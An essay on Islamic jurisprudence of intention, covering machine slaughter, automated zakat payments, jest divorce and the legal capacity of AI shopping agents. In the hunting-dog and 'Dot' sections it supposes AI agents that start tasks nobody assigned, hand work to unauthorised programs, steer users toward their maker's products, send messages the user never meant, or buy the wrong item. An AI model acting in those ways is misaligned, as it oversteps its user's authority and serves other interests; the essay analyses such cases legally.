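Certifying bodies follow different rules. The fatwa on HMC's website rejects an invocation by a bystander or by the person who starts the machine, though it says the latter may cover the first bird. The organisation that certified the Canadian plant accepted the rotating knife with a man beside it. According to Usmani, the managers were ready to switch to hand slaughter if local Muslims asked for it, but the certifier rejected the proposal.

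Halal Watch's *Truth*, an American defence of machine slaughter, describes a majority view that the practice is permitted if it meets all the conditions, and a minority view that only the first animal is lawful. The majority's support for machine slaughter does not settle much, since al-Kawthari also accepts a rotating blade that cuts the veins properly. He disputes whether anyone using it can meet the condition about God's name.

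Usmani proposed replacing the mechanical knife with about four Muslims who would cut the throats by hand, saying God's name over each bird. He reports that a plant in Réunion tried this without losing output, and that a larger one near Durban adopted it too. On a line of 140 birds a minute, each of the four would have to kill a bird about every 1.7 seconds, which leaves time to say a short invocation but not to think much about it. The Durban plant killed thousands of birds a day, so its line may have been slower than al-Kawthari's. Still, the proposal settles who the slaughterer is more convincingly than it solves the problem of speed.

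People who eat the chicken cannot make up for a missing invocation by saying it at the table. Some Muslims once told the Prophet that they had received meat without knowing whether anyone had spoken God's name over it, and he told them to say the name themselves and eat. Al-Kawthari takes this to mean that Muslims should assume other Muslims slaughter properly. He does not apply it to someone who knows that the butcher deliberately kept silent. By contrast, the religious teachers in Singapore thought that a user could supply the intention missing from a chatbot's answer.

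The person who asked al-Kawthari for his fatwa mentioned Muslims who kept buying machine-killed chicken because they thought any sin would fall on the certifier. They may be right about the sin if they trusted the certifier in good faith. But the certifier's guilt would not make the chicken lawful, because the validity of the slaughter is a ruling of legal effect, separate from the ruling on conduct that determines who is to blame.

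### Why the dog gets the easier rule

Usmani considers treating the person who starts the machine like a hunter. A hunter may say the invocation once, wait a long time, and eat several animals that his dog kills on one outing. If switching on a machine resembled sending out a dog, one invocation could cover the day's chickens. Usmani thinks the growing demand for meat gives the argument some force, since Islamic law often relaxes a rule to avoid hardship. He remains unconvinced and has issued no ruling in its favour, mainly because hand slaughter can meet the demand.

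A hunter invokes God's name once for several animals, while a butcher must invoke it over every sheep. At first sight this seems the wrong way round. A dog sees and smells the prey, chooses which animal to chase and may want it for itself. A machine's blade cuts whatever the rail brings, without perceiving or choosing anything, so its kills seem much more clearly the work of the person in charge.

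Ibn Qudama explains that the law accepts an invocation over the dog because the deer is out of reach and the hunter cannot do any better. A chicken on a hook is within reach, and somebody could say the invocation over it if the plant slowed down. The dog's ability to choose does not relax the rules for the hunter, and it is the reason he must meet several extra conditions that do not apply to a knife. The dog must be trained, must not set off by itself and must not have eaten from the catch.

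An AI agent, meaning software that pursues a goal by choosing its own steps, resembles the dog more than the blade. Somebody who switches on a rotating knife knows what every cut will be, but if he tells an agent to find a flat, book a builder or answer his letters, he does not know which options it will meet or which it will choose. The hunting rules at least address that situation, because they allow a person to own the result of a choice he did not make, so long as he sent the thing that made it and it was acting for him.

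The hunter's allowances don't automatically extend to people who use agents. The hunter is allowed to rely on the dog because he cannot catch the deer himself, but people often give agents tasks they could do in ten minutes. If an act requires personal attention to each item, as Usmani holds slaughter does, convenience alone would be a weak reason to drop the requirement.

Hanafis forgive the dog for bringing a hare instead of a deer because nobody can teach it to distinguish the one animal its master wanted from other suitable game. But a user can tell an agent exactly what he wants, and can tell it to stop if that is unavailable, so Malik's stricter rule may suit the agent better than it suited the dog.

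When an agent passes part of a job to another program that the user never authorised, that program is like the second dog in 'Adi's hadith. If nobody can tell which program produced the result, the hadith would count against treating the result as the user's act. An agent whose maker designed it to steer customers towards the maker's own products would be more like the dog that eats the hare, since it would be working at least partly for someone other than the user.

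An agent might also begin a task that nobody gave it. If it finished before the user noticed, it would be like the dog that slipped away, and the user's later approval would not count as having sent it. If he noticed halfway through and told it to hurry up, he would be like the hunter who shouts after a dog that has slipped away. Hanafis and Hanbalis would let that hunter eat the catch, but most Shafi'is would not.

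## Zakat paid by proxy or by automatic transfer

A Muslim who tells a bank to pay zakat, the obligatory alms, every month acts once and leaves the rest to the bank, much as a hunter does when he sends out a dog. Zakat is due only on wealth above a minimum (nisab), and on savings it is usually 2.5 per cent of what a person has held for a lunar year. Unlike hunting, paying zakat is an act of worship, and almost all jurists consider it void without intention. But they also let other people carry the money, choose the recipients and sometimes take the money by force, so they had to decide when the owner must form the intention and whether anyone else can form it instead.

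### Worship and debt

IslamicStudies.info's *Fiqh-us-Sunnah, Volume 3* defines zakat as the part of a person's wealth designated for the poor, and adds that the Quran links it with prayer in eighty-two verses. Zakat requires an intention if it is like prayer, but not if the money already belongs to the poor, because paying it is then like repaying a debt.

In some ways jurists do treat zakat as a debt, which a person can owe without knowing it. Al-Juraysi's *Intention in Zakat and Its New Cases*, a Saudi doctoral thesis that the kingdom's zakat authority has published in summary, holds that zakat is due on a grazing herd even if the owner does not know the herd is his. According to Islam and Ihsan's *What are the conditions required for the validity of zakat?*, an owner who sets zakat aside and loses it before it reaches the poor still has to pay.

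A payment that would settle an ordinary debt may not count as zakat. The National Zakat Foundation, a British body, says in *Intention (niyyat) when paying Zakat* that a donation is not zakat if the donor did not intend it as zakat. A man who gives a poor family exactly what he owes, but as a present, still owes zakat. The Federal Territories Mufti Office's *Setting Intention of Paying Zakat* gives the familiar reason that intention distinguishes zakat from other charity.

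Maqsood (2025), in *The Ruling on taking Zakat without the Owner's Intention*, mentions one dissenter, the eighth-century Syrian jurist al-Awza'i, who reportedly required no intention. Ibn Qudama says al-Awza'i considered zakat a debt like any other. Later jurists dismissed his view as eccentric, but many of them also compare zakat to a debt when they excuse an owner from intending it.

### When the owner must intend

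A prayer follows its intention within minutes, but zakat may take weeks to pass from the owner through an agent to a poor family. Hadith Collection's *Fiqh us Sunnah* reports that Malik and al-Shafi'i required the intention at the time of payment. Abu Hanifa also accepted it when the owner set the money aside, and Ahmad allowed it slightly before payment. The National Zakat Foundation attributes Abu Hanifa's rule to the Malikis and Shafi'is as well, perhaps because it describes the later schools rather than their founders.

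*Al-Wajeez fi Iydah Qawaid al-Fiqh al-Kulliyah*, an Arabic book on legal maxims, says that most jurists accept an intention formed when the owner sets the zakat aside or appoints someone to pay it. Some Hanafis and Shafi'is require the intention at the time of delivery, whether to the ruler or to the recipients. The book prefers the majority view because the stricter rule causes hardship. For example, a merchant who gives small sums to forty families would have to renew his intention for each one.

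Hanafis even allow the intention to come after the payment. *Appointing an organisation to distribute one's zakaat*, from the South African fatwa service Muftionline, quotes their rule that an owner who gave money without intending zakat may still form the intention while the poor person has the money. If he gives a poor neighbour 50 on Monday and intends it as zakat only on Tuesday, the gift can still count, provided she has not spent it.

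If the owner pays zakat through an agent, the Federal Territories Mufti Office requires him to form the intention when he hands over the money. The agent need not form an intention when he distributes it, although it is better if he does. The agent's intention is not enough if the owner had none. The same rules apply when the owner pays an official zakat body. The Office of Al-Sistani also tells the owner to form the intention when he hands zakat to an agent.

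So one person can supply the intention while another, who may be thinking about something else, makes the payment. The council in Mecca did not allow this kind of separation for the call to prayer. The difference seems to be that zakat is a giving up of wealth, which a person can do through someone else, whereas the call and the prayer are worship done with the body.

### How specific the intention must be

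The owner has to mean the payment as zakat, but he need not use any particular words. Jurists disagree more about whether he must also decide which of his possessions it is for. The Office of Al-Sistani considers a man who owes zakat on forty sheep and on fifteen mithqals (a unit of weight) of gold. If he hands over a sheep without deciding which it is for, it counts for the sheep. If he hands over cash without deciding, it could be for either. Some jurists would divide it between the sheep and the gold, but Al-Sistani thinks it probably counts for neither and remains the man's property.

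Al-Juraysi adds that an intention has to be firm, and that a person's beliefs can undermine it. If someone gives his zakat to a man he believes is rich, but who is actually poor, the money has reached a proper recipient. The giver must still pay again, because he thought the recipient was ineligible and so could not seriously have intended to fulfil his duty. Other jurists accept the payment, which would make sense if they think of zakat as a debt.

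### Guardians and unauthorised payers

A six-year-old who inherits 10,000 cannot form the intention to pay zakat on it. This is not a problem for Hanafis, because they do not impose zakat on the savings of children or the insane. They see zakat as worship, which God requires only of accountable people. The Federal Territories Mufti Office cites the modern Syrian jurist Wahba al-Zuhayli, who lists adulthood and reason among the conditions that make zakat obligatory.

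The other three schools do impose it. They regard zakat as a claim on the wealth, so it is due whatever the owner's age, just as compensation is due from a child's money when the child breaks something. Malik reports that 'Umar told guardians to trade with orphans' money so that zakat would not use it up. The guardian pays the 250 from the child's money and forms the intention himself. Hanafis allow something similar for zakat al-fitr, a small payment for each person at the end of Ramadan. Maqsood quotes a Hanafi commentary by al-Jassas, which says a father may pay it for his young son because the intention of someone in authority replaces that of the person under his authority.

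A guardian who pays zakat for a child intends his own act, which is making the payment, and the law credits the payment to the child. This is consistent with al-Juraysi's statement that nobody can intend another person's act, although the two seem to conflict. The guardian needs authority over the child's affairs, but he doesn't need to know what the child intends.

Most adults have no guardian, so they have to give permission. Islamic Bulletin's *Taleemul Haq*, a primer, accepts zakat that one person pays at another's request, and says that the person who asked then owes him the money. Without a request, jurists disagree. Al-Juraysi lists five opinions on paying zakat al-fitr for an adult who has not intended it:

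- It is never valid.
- It is valid only for a member of the payer's household.
- It is valid only for a member of the household for whom he customarily pays.
- It is always valid.
- It is valid if the money belonged to the other person and he approves.

Al-Juraysi prefers the strictest view. For the same reason, he objects to charities that buy and distribute food for zakat al-fitr using money they expect to receive later. Defenders of the practice say that donors have given permission by custom and that they approve what the charity did when they later pay. Al-Juraysi replies that nobody had appointed the charity when it handed out the food.

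### Taking zakat by force

If an owner refuses to pay zakat, the ruler may take it. Jurists who allow this agree that the payment is valid outwardly, meaning the state may not demand the money again. Maqsood explains that they disagree about whether it is also valid inwardly, between the owner and God.

According to most Hanafis, the Malikis, and the dominant opinion among Shafi'is and Hanbalis, zakat that the ruler collects from an unwilling owner counts as paid. They cite God's command to the Prophet to take alms from people's wealth, which contains no condition that the owners be willing. They also argue that if the payment did not count, the owner would still owe zakat, and the ruler could keep collecting it until nothing was left. Ibn Qudama reasons that an owner who refuses cannot supply an intention, so the requirement of intention lapses, as it does for a child.

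Neither of the last two arguments is very strong. Even if the payment were only outwardly valid, the ruler could not collect it twice. Unlike a child, the man who refuses could form the intention but chooses not to. The majority has a stronger argument when it compares the ruler to a guardian, whose own intention is enough because of his authority. Maqsood, who agrees with the majority, also compares the ruler to a judge who takes money from a debtor to pay a creditor.

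Other Shafi'is and Hanbalis, including the fourteenth-century scholar Ibn Taymiyya, accept only outward validity. They compare the owner to someone whom the authorities force to pray, who goes through the movements but has not prayed in God's sight. The majority answers that a person can pay zakat on another's behalf but cannot perform another's prayer. Ibn Taymiyya's side also cites a verse in which God refuses the contributions of people who give unwillingly. The verse also mentions their disbelief, so it may not apply to a believer who is only stingy.

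Some Hanafis, among them al-Kasani, say that forced payment does not count. In the view Hanafis normally follow, which Maqsood takes from the sixteenth-century jurist Ibn Nujaym, whether it counts depends on the type of wealth. The ruler may collect zakat on visible wealth, such as crops and livestock, and doing so discharges the owner's duty. The ruler has no authority over hidden wealth, such as money at home, so zakat taken from it by force does not discharge the duty.

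Bank deposits are hard to class as either visible or hidden wealth. In Pakistan, where most Muslims are Hanafi, General Zia-ul-Haq's government made zakat collection compulsory in 1980. Banks deduct 2.5 per cent from certain accounts on the first day of Ramadan, and the law treats the deduction as the account holder's own payment, whether or not he intended it. Maqsood counts bank accounts as visible wealth. This is reasonable if "hidden" wealth means wealth that an official would have to investigate to find, since a bank already knows the balance.

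Account holders can opt out by swearing that their school of law does not require them to pay in this way. In 1999, the Supreme Court confirmed that Muslims of every school can opt out, not only Shi'is. Maqsood still thinks the system neglects worship, and recommends that Islamic banks check the payer's intention before deducting anything.

### 250 in twelve instalments

Suppose a nurse keeps 10,000 in savings for a lunar year, in a currency where that sum is above the minimum for zakat. She would owe nothing on 10,000 ringgit, for example. *An Implementation of E-Zakāh Payment in Malaysia from the Sharī‘ah Perspective* (Megat Laksana and Mohamad Hairolny, 2025) gives the minimum as the value of 85 grams of gold, or about 36,700 ringgit at 431.85 ringgit a gram. If her savings are above the minimum, she owes 2.5 per cent, or 250, and an app sends one-twelfth of that, about 20.83, to a zakat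 charity every month.

It matters when the twelve months begin. AboutIslam reports that most scholars allow monthly payments in advance, though Malikis generally do not allow them so early. In IslamOnline's *Paying Zakah on Monthly Basis*, the economist Monzer Kahf tells people to estimate what they will owe at the end of the lunar year, pay during the year, and settle any balance when it ends. If the nurse starts her instalments only after the year ends, she is late, and *Paying Zakat in monthly installments* reports that most scholars forbid any delay once zakat is due.

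Donors may have good reasons to delay. In Saleha Islam's *Distributing Zakat In Monthly Instalments*, a questioner fears that a family without income would spend the whole sum early. Al-Juraysi would let an owner wait about a month for a needier recipient if nobody suffers from the delay, but spreading payments over twelve months takes much longer. Even payments in advance can finish slightly late. A lunar year has 354 days, so if the app pays at the end of each calendar month, the twelfth payment arrives about eleven days late.

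The table shows how much of the 250 counts as zakat under each of the two main rules on timing, for four versions of the arrangement, all with payments made in advance.

| What the nurse does | If she must intend each payment as it leaves | If an earlier intention is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each payment as zakat | 250 | 250 |
| Gives one instruction and remembers it every month | 250 | 250 |
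| Gives one instruction and forgets it after the third payment | 62.50 | 250 |
| Gives no instruction, and the bank's software pays | 0 | 0 |

Approving each payment is the safest option, but the payer can tap a screen without intending to pay zakat. If she mistakes the request for her phone bill and approves it without reading it, the money goes to the poor but she has not paid zakat. Megat Laksana and Mohamad Hairolny accept electronic zakat if the payer has the intention at the moment of payment. Neither they nor the Federal Territories Mufti Office, in *The Ruling on Paying Zakat Fitrah Online*, requires a spoken contract with a collector. The app can therefore leave out this step, but its screen should at least show that the payment is zakat.

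The Islamic Religious Council of Singapore (Muis) already offers the version with a single instruction, as zakat by direct debit. Its *Zakat GIRO Application Form* contains one written intention, in which the payer declares that the monthly amount is his obligatory zakat, for God. The authorisation continues until someone cancels it. Muis advertises that the blessings "remain the same". *Can I pay Zakat in instalments using a credit card?*, also from Muis, recommends direct debit to people who prefer to pay monthly. Muftionline also permits a monthly debit order to an aid organisation, if the organisation knows the rules of zakat and spends the money properly.

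The form also deals with the problem of Al-Sistani's unlabelled cash by having separate lines for savings, business, gold, shares and insurance. It does not accept cents, so the nurse would have to pay either 20 a month and end up 10 short over the year, or 21 a month and pay 2 too much. Muis tells people who underpay to pay the difference separately. Those who overpay may intend the excess as next year's zakat or as voluntary charity.

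Kahf's condition is stricter because he asks the payer to keep zakat in mind whenever she makes a payment. If signing the form counts as making all twelve payments, she met this condition when she signed. But if each payment happens when the money leaves her account, she would need to remember zakat every month, and a reminder from the app would help her meet the condition.

The nurse who forgets her instruction has not withdrawn it. On the majority's rule, she seems no worse off than someone who gives his agent the whole sum and thinks no more about it, since neither he nor the agent has to be thinking of zakat when the poor receive it. But unlike his money, hers stays in her account, and some later instalments may come from wages she had not earned when she signed. Jurists who accept an intention only when the owner sets aside particular money might object, but those who accept it when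 the owner appoints someone to pay have less reason to.

In the last version, the bank has neither her permission nor any authority over her, so on the usual rules none of the money counts and she still owes 250. Part of it might count under the Hanafi rule on late intention. If she discovers the payments after the fifth and approves them, and the poor have already spent the first four, only the fifth could count, and she would still owe about 229. Al-Juraysi would probably reject the fifth payment too, as he does when charities pay first and get permission later.

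If the state had ordered the deduction, as in Pakistan, most jurists would accept the whole 250, even if the software were identical and the nurse were just as unaware of what it was doing. The two cases differ in the authority of whoever ordered the payment.

### One intention for later payments

A single intention is easier to justify for zakat than for machine slaughter. Al-Kawthari treats each chicken as a separate slaughter that needs its own invocation, but the twelve instalments together discharge one duty. The next year's zakat is a new duty, however, and because the nurse's instruction runs until she cancels it, her original intention would have to cover that too. Jurists disagree about a similar case in Ramadan. Malikis accept one intention on the first night for the whole month's fasting, while the other schools require a new one for each day. A jurist who follows the stricter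 rule might ask the nurse to renew her intention every year, when she has to recalculate the amount anyway.

She could instead tell the software to pay whatever zakat she owes. Zulkepli, Muneem and colleagues (2026), in *A Shariah Analysis on Artificial Intelligence*, report that automated investment advisers such as Wahed are expanding into zakat management. This instruction resembles the intention Ahmad permits for prayer, where a person intends the obligatory prayer of the moment without naming it. It identifies the payment as zakat and leaves the software to work out the amount. A human agent may also choose the recipients, so the nurse need not know which families get the money.

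But the software cannot legally be her agent, because AI has no legal capacity, as Zulkepli and colleagues also hold. If the bank is her agent and the software its tool, the rule about forming the intention when appointing an agent still applies. If she runs the software on her own phone, there may be no agent. She would then be paying each instalment herself and would have to rely on jurists who accept an intention formed before payment.

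A general intention also cannot make up for an underpayment. If her savings grow to 16,000 the following year, she owes 400. The fixed instruction would leave her 150 short. The more general instruction should adjust the payment, but if the software miscalculates and pays 300, she still owes 100, even though she intended to pay the full amount.

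## Contracts, divorces and AI agents that buy and sell

Someone whose software underpays her zakat still owes the rest to God, who knows what she meant to pay. In a sale or a divorce, another person has heard the speaker's words and may have acted on them, but cannot know what the speaker intended. A shopkeeper who has handed over the goods wants to be paid, even if the buyer later claims to have meant something else. Jurists therefore had to decide when words bind people who did not mean them. The same problem arises when an AI agent shops for its user, because the shop receives an order that no human wrote.

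### Marriage and divorce in jest

In a hadith reported by his companion Abu Hurayra, the Prophet says that three things are serious whether people do them in earnest or in jest: marriage, divorce, and taking back a wife after a revocable divorce. If a man tells his wife "You are divorced" to amuse his friends, most Sunni jurists hold that he has divorced her. They generally consider a joking marriage binding too, although according to one report Malik held that it is not. Twelver Shi'i jurists require a genuine intention to divorce as well as two witnesses, so for them the joke has no effect.

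The hadith seems to clash with the saying that actions are only by intentions. Hanafi theorists reconcile the two by separating the words from their consequence. The joker chooses to speak and knows what the words mean, so the consequence follows even though he does not want it. A man who says the same words in his sleep has chosen nothing, so he is still married. The speaker only has to mean to say the words, which is about as much intention as Karamali requires of someone reciting the Quran.

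Hanafis do not extend this to sales. If two friends pretend to sell a house for fun, ownership does not pass, because the Quran permits trade by mutual consent and neither of them consented to the result. Hanafis explain that people can cancel a sale or reserve a right to withdraw from it, whereas a divorce takes effect at once. Hanbalis also disregard a joking sale, but the preferred Shafi'i view is that it binds.

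Hanafis hold that a man who pronounces a divorce under threat has divorced his wife, because he chose to speak as the lesser of two evils. The other three schools disagree, citing a hadith in which God pardons Muslims for what others force them to do. Hanafis also don't require intention for ablution, so a man who falls into a river can perform a valid one by accident.

### Explicit and allusive words

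Jurists divide the words of divorce into explicit and allusive ones. An explicit formula uses the word *talaq*, "divorce", and takes effect without inquiry into what the husband intended. Shafi'is also count as explicit two other words that the Quran uses for parting. An allusive formula, such as "Go back to your family" or "You are free", can mean divorce or something milder, depending on what the husband intended.

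The schools differ on what can replace that intention. If a wife has just asked for a divorce and her husband answers "You are free", a Hanafi or Hanbali judge may treat the circumstances as proof and ignore his claim that he meant she was free to visit her sister. Shafi'is require the intention itself. Malikis treat the strongest allusions almost like explicit words, but they also accept a divorce in unrelated words, such as "Give me water", if the husband meant them as a divorce.

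Hanafis often give one answer for the court and another for the conscience. If a husband says *talaq* and insists he meant that his wife was loose from a rope, the judge disregards his explanation. A mufti may still tell him that, if he is being truthful, God regards them as married. The Prophet said that he judged between litigants by what he heard, and warned that anyone who won another's property by eloquence was taking a piece of fire.

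Suppose a husband lets an AI assistant answer his messages, and during a quarrel it writes to his wife, "Go back to your family." He has not divorced her, because the words are allusive and he did not intend a divorce by them. The same would be true if the assistant had used the word *talaq*. A man may appoint someone to pronounce a divorce for him, but permission to answer messages is not such an appointment. He would have difficulty proving that he didn't write the message, because it came from his account and his wife had good reason to think it was his.

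### A sale that hides a loan

A man needs 1,000 now, but Islamic law forbids anyone to lend it to him at interest. A dealer sells him a car for 1,200, payable in a year, and immediately buys it back for 1,000 in cash. The man now has 1,000 and a debt of 1,200. Jurists call this arrangement *'ina*. Each sale would be valid on its own.

Al-Shafi'i accepted both sales, provided that neither contract made the other a condition. He compared them to selling a sword to someone who privately means to commit murder with it. The buyer's intention is wicked, but the sale is valid. Malikis and Hanbalis consider the arrangement void, and Hanafis reject the second sale while the first price remains unpaid. Malikis forbid such pairs of sales in general because people so often use them to evade the ban on interest, and they do not need proof that these particular parties planned to do so.

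Jurists usually apply the maxim that purposes and meanings count in contracts, not words and forms, to purposes that anyone can read from the deal, so it does not necessarily contradict al-Shafi'i's position. The Ottoman civil code gives the example of a sale in which the seller may recover the property by returning the price, which it treats as a pledge for a debt. A "gift" on condition that the recipient pays a stated sum is likewise a sale. Al-Suyuti, himself a Shafi'i, presented the maxim as a question, whether the form or the meaning of a contract counts, and said that the preferred answer varies from case to case. Neither side would release a buyer merely because he had silently wanted something else, and the dispute is largely about how much of the surrounding arrangement a judge may consider.

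| | Hanafi | Maliki | Shafi'i | Hanbali |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divorce in jest | Binds | Binds | Binds | Binds |
| Divorce under threat | Binds | Does not bind | Does not bind | Does not bind |
| Allusive words of divorce | Need intention or telling circumstances | Strong allusions bind without intention | Need intention | Need intention or telling circumstances |
| Sale in jest | No ownership passes | Depends on the form of words | Binds, on the preferred view | Does not bind |
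| Sale and buy-back for less | Second sale invalid while the first price is unpaid | Void | Valid if neither sale is a condition of the other | Void |

### Whose offer the shop receives

On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, Fortune reported. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts its user connects. Suppose a student tells one to buy her a laptop for under 1,000. It compares shops, chooses a laptop and orders it while she is asleep.

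A sale needs an offer and an acceptance. The student's instruction named neither a seller nor a product model, so it was not an offer to any shop. The order the AI agent placed was definite enough to be an offer, but the student has never seen it.

Jurists have long accepted contracts by letter, and many accept contracts by conduct. Saparwadi, Priyono and Setyowati (2026), in *Determining Legal Status and Liability of Autonomous Artificial Intelligence System*, give the vending machine as a modern example of a sale by conduct. They extend the idea to smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement when certain conditions occur. AXA's Fizzy insurance, for example, automatically paid passengers whose flights were at least two hours late. The insurer and the passenger had agreed on all the terms beforehand, so the program only had to check the delay. A shopping agent also has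 to choose what to buy and from whom. Saparwadi and colleagues ask whose offer an autonomous system expresses, and whether a person's consent still holds when the system does something nobody predicted.

They find such contracts easier to justify in Hanafi law, where offer and acceptance are the only pillar of a contract, than in the other schools, which also count the parties as a pillar. The difference is probably smaller than it looks, because Hanafis still require competent parties as a condition. In any school, the parties can be the student and the shop. She has consented in advance to a range of purchases, so the question is whether the order falls within it.

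Hanafi law already limits how vague an instruction may be when one person buys for another. The instruction must name the kind of thing and either its description or its price, unless it leaves the choice entirely to the agent. "A laptop for under 1,000" is specific enough because it names the kind and the price, but "Buy me some equipment" would be too vague.

### Tool, agent or limited person

If the student had sent her brother to the shop, he would have been her appointed agent (wakil), and his acts would have bound her. An agent needs the legal capacity (ahliyya) to perform binding acts, not just the capacity to hold rights and debts, which even a baby has. Zulkepli and colleagues quote a standard to this effect from AAOIFI, a body that sets rules for Islamic finance. They also cite Malaysia's central bank, which requires the parties to one kind of financing sale to be natural persons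 or legal entities with capacity. For a natural person, this includes a sound mind and the ability to tell what is harmful from what is beneficial.

Zulkepli and colleagues conclude that AI is a tool. They consider comparing it to a minor who acts through a guardian, but reject the comparison because a child grows into full responsibility and AI does not. That difference is not decisive by itself, because jurists recognise the rights and debts even of insane people who never recover. Their stronger reason is that AI lacks both purpose and legal personality. They attribute its actions to whoever designs, owns or uses it. For a purchase, that has to be the user, because the designer never agreed to the purchase.

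*Artificial Intelligence as a Digital Wakil* defends the opposite label, agent (wakil). Harman, Zainal and colleagues (2025) point to automated investment advisers such as Wahed, which select permitted investments for clients within set limits. They accept AI in this role if people supervise it, its methods are transparent and the institution using it takes full responsibility. But they concede that AI lacks the reason and moral accountability to enter a contract of agency independently, and at one point they call it a smart tool. Their "digital wakil" therefore hardly qualifies as a legal agent, even though it does an agent's work.

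Saparwadi and colleagues try to close this gap with restricted agency, in which the program's settings define the limits of its authority. They admit that AI does not meet the requirement of reason, but argue that the requirement exists to ensure an agent can understand and carry out its task, and that AI often carries out such tasks better than people do. They also propose a "functional" discernment, the ability to check conditions and reject faulty input, but say this does not amount to reason.

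Hanafi law has a closer precedent than the one they use. A child who understands buying and selling may act as an adult's agent, and if the child has no permission to trade, the seller claims the price from the adult. They want roughly the same arrangement for AI, in which the agent's acts bind someone else and the agent itself owes nothing. But the precedent does not answer Zulkepli and colleagues, because the child is a human being who understands what a sale is.

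The third analysis would treat the software as a person with limited capacity. Sitiris and Busari (2024), in *The Legal Capacity (al-Ahliyyah) of Artificial Intelligence from an Islamic Jurisprudential Perspective*, find too little evidence to give AI the full capacity of a natural person, but think Islamic law can accommodate an artificial person. They draw on interdiction, by which a court or the law restricts someone's power to act. Hanafis protect the public by applying it to an irresponsible mufti, an ignorant doctor and a bankrupt who hires out transport he cannot provide. Sitiris and Busari suggest restricting AI for the same reason.

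Interdiction takes away a power that somebody already has, so it cannot show that AI has any power. They also propose that an owner should answer for AI as an employer does for an employee. That would help an accident victim more than it would help a shop that wants to know who bought its laptop.

Companies are a better precedent. Yunos, Wan Saifuddin and Hamdan (2024), in *The Concept of Al-'Ahliyyah and Takyif Fiqhiyy for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, recount how some modern jurists accepted companies as legal persons by comparing them to the public treasury and charitable endowments, while others refused. Yunos et al. still think the soundest approach is to classify robots as objects. They cite al-Taftazani, a fourteenth-century theologian, who held that even a non-human creature with reason would have no rights or duties, because God gave the necessary attribute only to human beings. But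 they think Islamic law would allow robots a limited legal personality in future if the world's legal systems adopt one.

Yunos and colleagues also report that lawyers who want to go further argue that software that could only hold rights and debts still could not make a contract, because that requires the capacity to act. Giving a Dot its own bank account would therefore not be enough to make it a buyer.

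### The slave authorised to trade

Yunos and colleagues suggest that if robots ever become limited persons, jurists could use the classical rules on slaves as a model. Saparwadi and colleagues compare AI to a slave whose master allowed him to trade, and who could make binding sales and purchases although he was his master's property. They call this the most precise analogy for AI, but later class it as an inferior analogy because a slave had reason and lacked only freedom, whereas software has no reason.

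In classical Hanafi law, a trading slave's creditors could have him sold to pay them, unless his master chose to pay instead. In Shafi'i law, they could claim the slave's trading stock and earnings. The master's other wealth was generally safe, although Saparwadi and colleagues say that all the slave's trading debts fell on the master. A faithful modern version of these rules would let a shop claim only the money the user had set aside for the software, whereas Saparwadi and colleagues want users to bear full responsibility.

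Hanafis also did not count a slave as an authorised trader merely because his master had sent him on an errand to buy particular clothes or food for the household. The analogy with an authorised trader therefore suits software that runs an online shop better than it suits a Dot buying one laptop.

### What the Fiqh Academy decided

The International Islamic Fiqh Academy's *Resolution No. 258 (3/26) Artificial Intelligence* (2025), passed in Doha that May, makes developing and using AI permissible by default, on condition that the purposes for which it is created, used and funded are lawful, as are its outcomes. Other conditions concern benefit and harm, respect for religion, privacy, security and honesty. The resolution leaves open whether AI may have legal personality and recommends a study of the question.

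Judging by the papers it had received, the academy could have settled the question. *Kerangka Fiqh bagi Kecerdasan Buatan dalam Islam* (Ashaari, Subri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed all 33 papers, which came from writers in twenty countries. Eight dealt mainly with legal capacity, and all eight denied that AI can be an accountable person. Shawqi Allam, the former mufti of Egypt, was among the firmest. Muhammad Akram Laldin of Malaysia was the most open. He set out three possibilities, which were no capacity at all, a limited capacity to hold rights and duties, and a capacity to act in certain settings. On his approach, the law might recognise what AI does in managing property or carrying out automatic contracts, but not in matters that require intention and moral awareness.

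A sale could therefore be among the automatic contracts Laldin has in mind if it requires only an outward exchange of offer and acceptance. If it requires consent in the heart, a human being has to provide that consent.

The condition about outcomes may matter as much as the one about purposes. Someone could ask an agent for the cheapest way to raise 1,000 without paying interest, and the agent could propose a sale and buy-back that the user had never heard of. The user would not have intended to evade anything, so a jurist who looked only for a bad purpose might not find one. Malikis would still reject the arrangement, because their rule does not depend on proof of a plan.

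Resolution 258 also cites the academy's Resolution No. 230, which concerns smart contracts and methods of reversing them. The parties to an ordinary sale can agree to undo it, but a smart contract may already have moved the money and be unable to take it back. The buyer would then need the seller to cooperate in a second transaction that returns the money.

### The wrong laptop for 950

The student's Dot buys a laptop for 950. She wanted a different model, the shop accepts no returns, and she could resell the laptop for 800. Who has to pay depends partly on what she told the Dot.

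If she said only "a laptop for under 1,000", the Dot did as she asked. Her unspoken preference does not help her under any of the three analyses, just as it would not if she had sent her brother. The shop keeps the 950, and if she resells the laptop she loses 150.

Now suppose she named the model she wanted and the Dot bought another. If the Dot is a tool, the order is hers, as if she had clicked on the wrong picture, and the shop can hold her to it because it received a clear order from her account. She could compare the mistake to a slip of the tongue, which some jurists excuse if the speaker can prove it. The app probably kept her instruction, which would give her better evidence than most people who plead a slip. But the shop never saw that instruction, and a judge might ask why the shop should suffer for her choice of tool.

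If the Dot is an agent by appointment, it has exceeded its authority. In Hanafi law, a human agent who buys the wrong thing normally buys it for himself and has to pay for it. Shafi'is generally consider the purchase void if he used the principal's money. The principal may sometimes be glad that the agent didn't follow instructions. The Prophet gave 'Urwa al-Bariqi a dinar to buy a sheep. 'Urwa bought two, sold one of them for a dinar, and came back with a sheep and a dinar, and the Prophet blessed his trading.

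The student does not welcome it, and the Dot cannot pay 950 or use a laptop. The Hanafi rule therefore leaves the purchase with a buyer that does not exist in law. Saparwadi and colleagues give two incompatible answers. In one passage, a system that acts outside its settings has exceeded its authority, so its principal is not automatically liable. In another, the user or programmer is liable for everything it does, even what nobody could predict. On the first answer, the shop would probably have to take the laptop back and refund the 950. On the second, the loss of 150 would fall on the student, the programmer or both, but it is unclear how they would divide it.

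If the Dot is a limited person, it can be the buyer. Suppose she had put 1,000 into its fund. The shop takes 950, and selling the laptop for 800 brings the fund back up to 850, so she loses 150, just as she would if the Dot were a tool. The result differs when the fund is too small to cover the price. If it held only 300 and the shop had sent the laptop on credit, the shop could not claim the other 650 from her, though it might recover the laptop.

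| The Dot as | She named only the kind and price | She named a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | She owes 950 | She owes 950, unless a judge excuses the mistake |
| Agent by appointment | She owes 950 | A human agent would usually owe it, but software cannot, so the cost falls on her, the shop or the programmer |
| Limited person | Its fund owes 950 | Its fund owes 950 |

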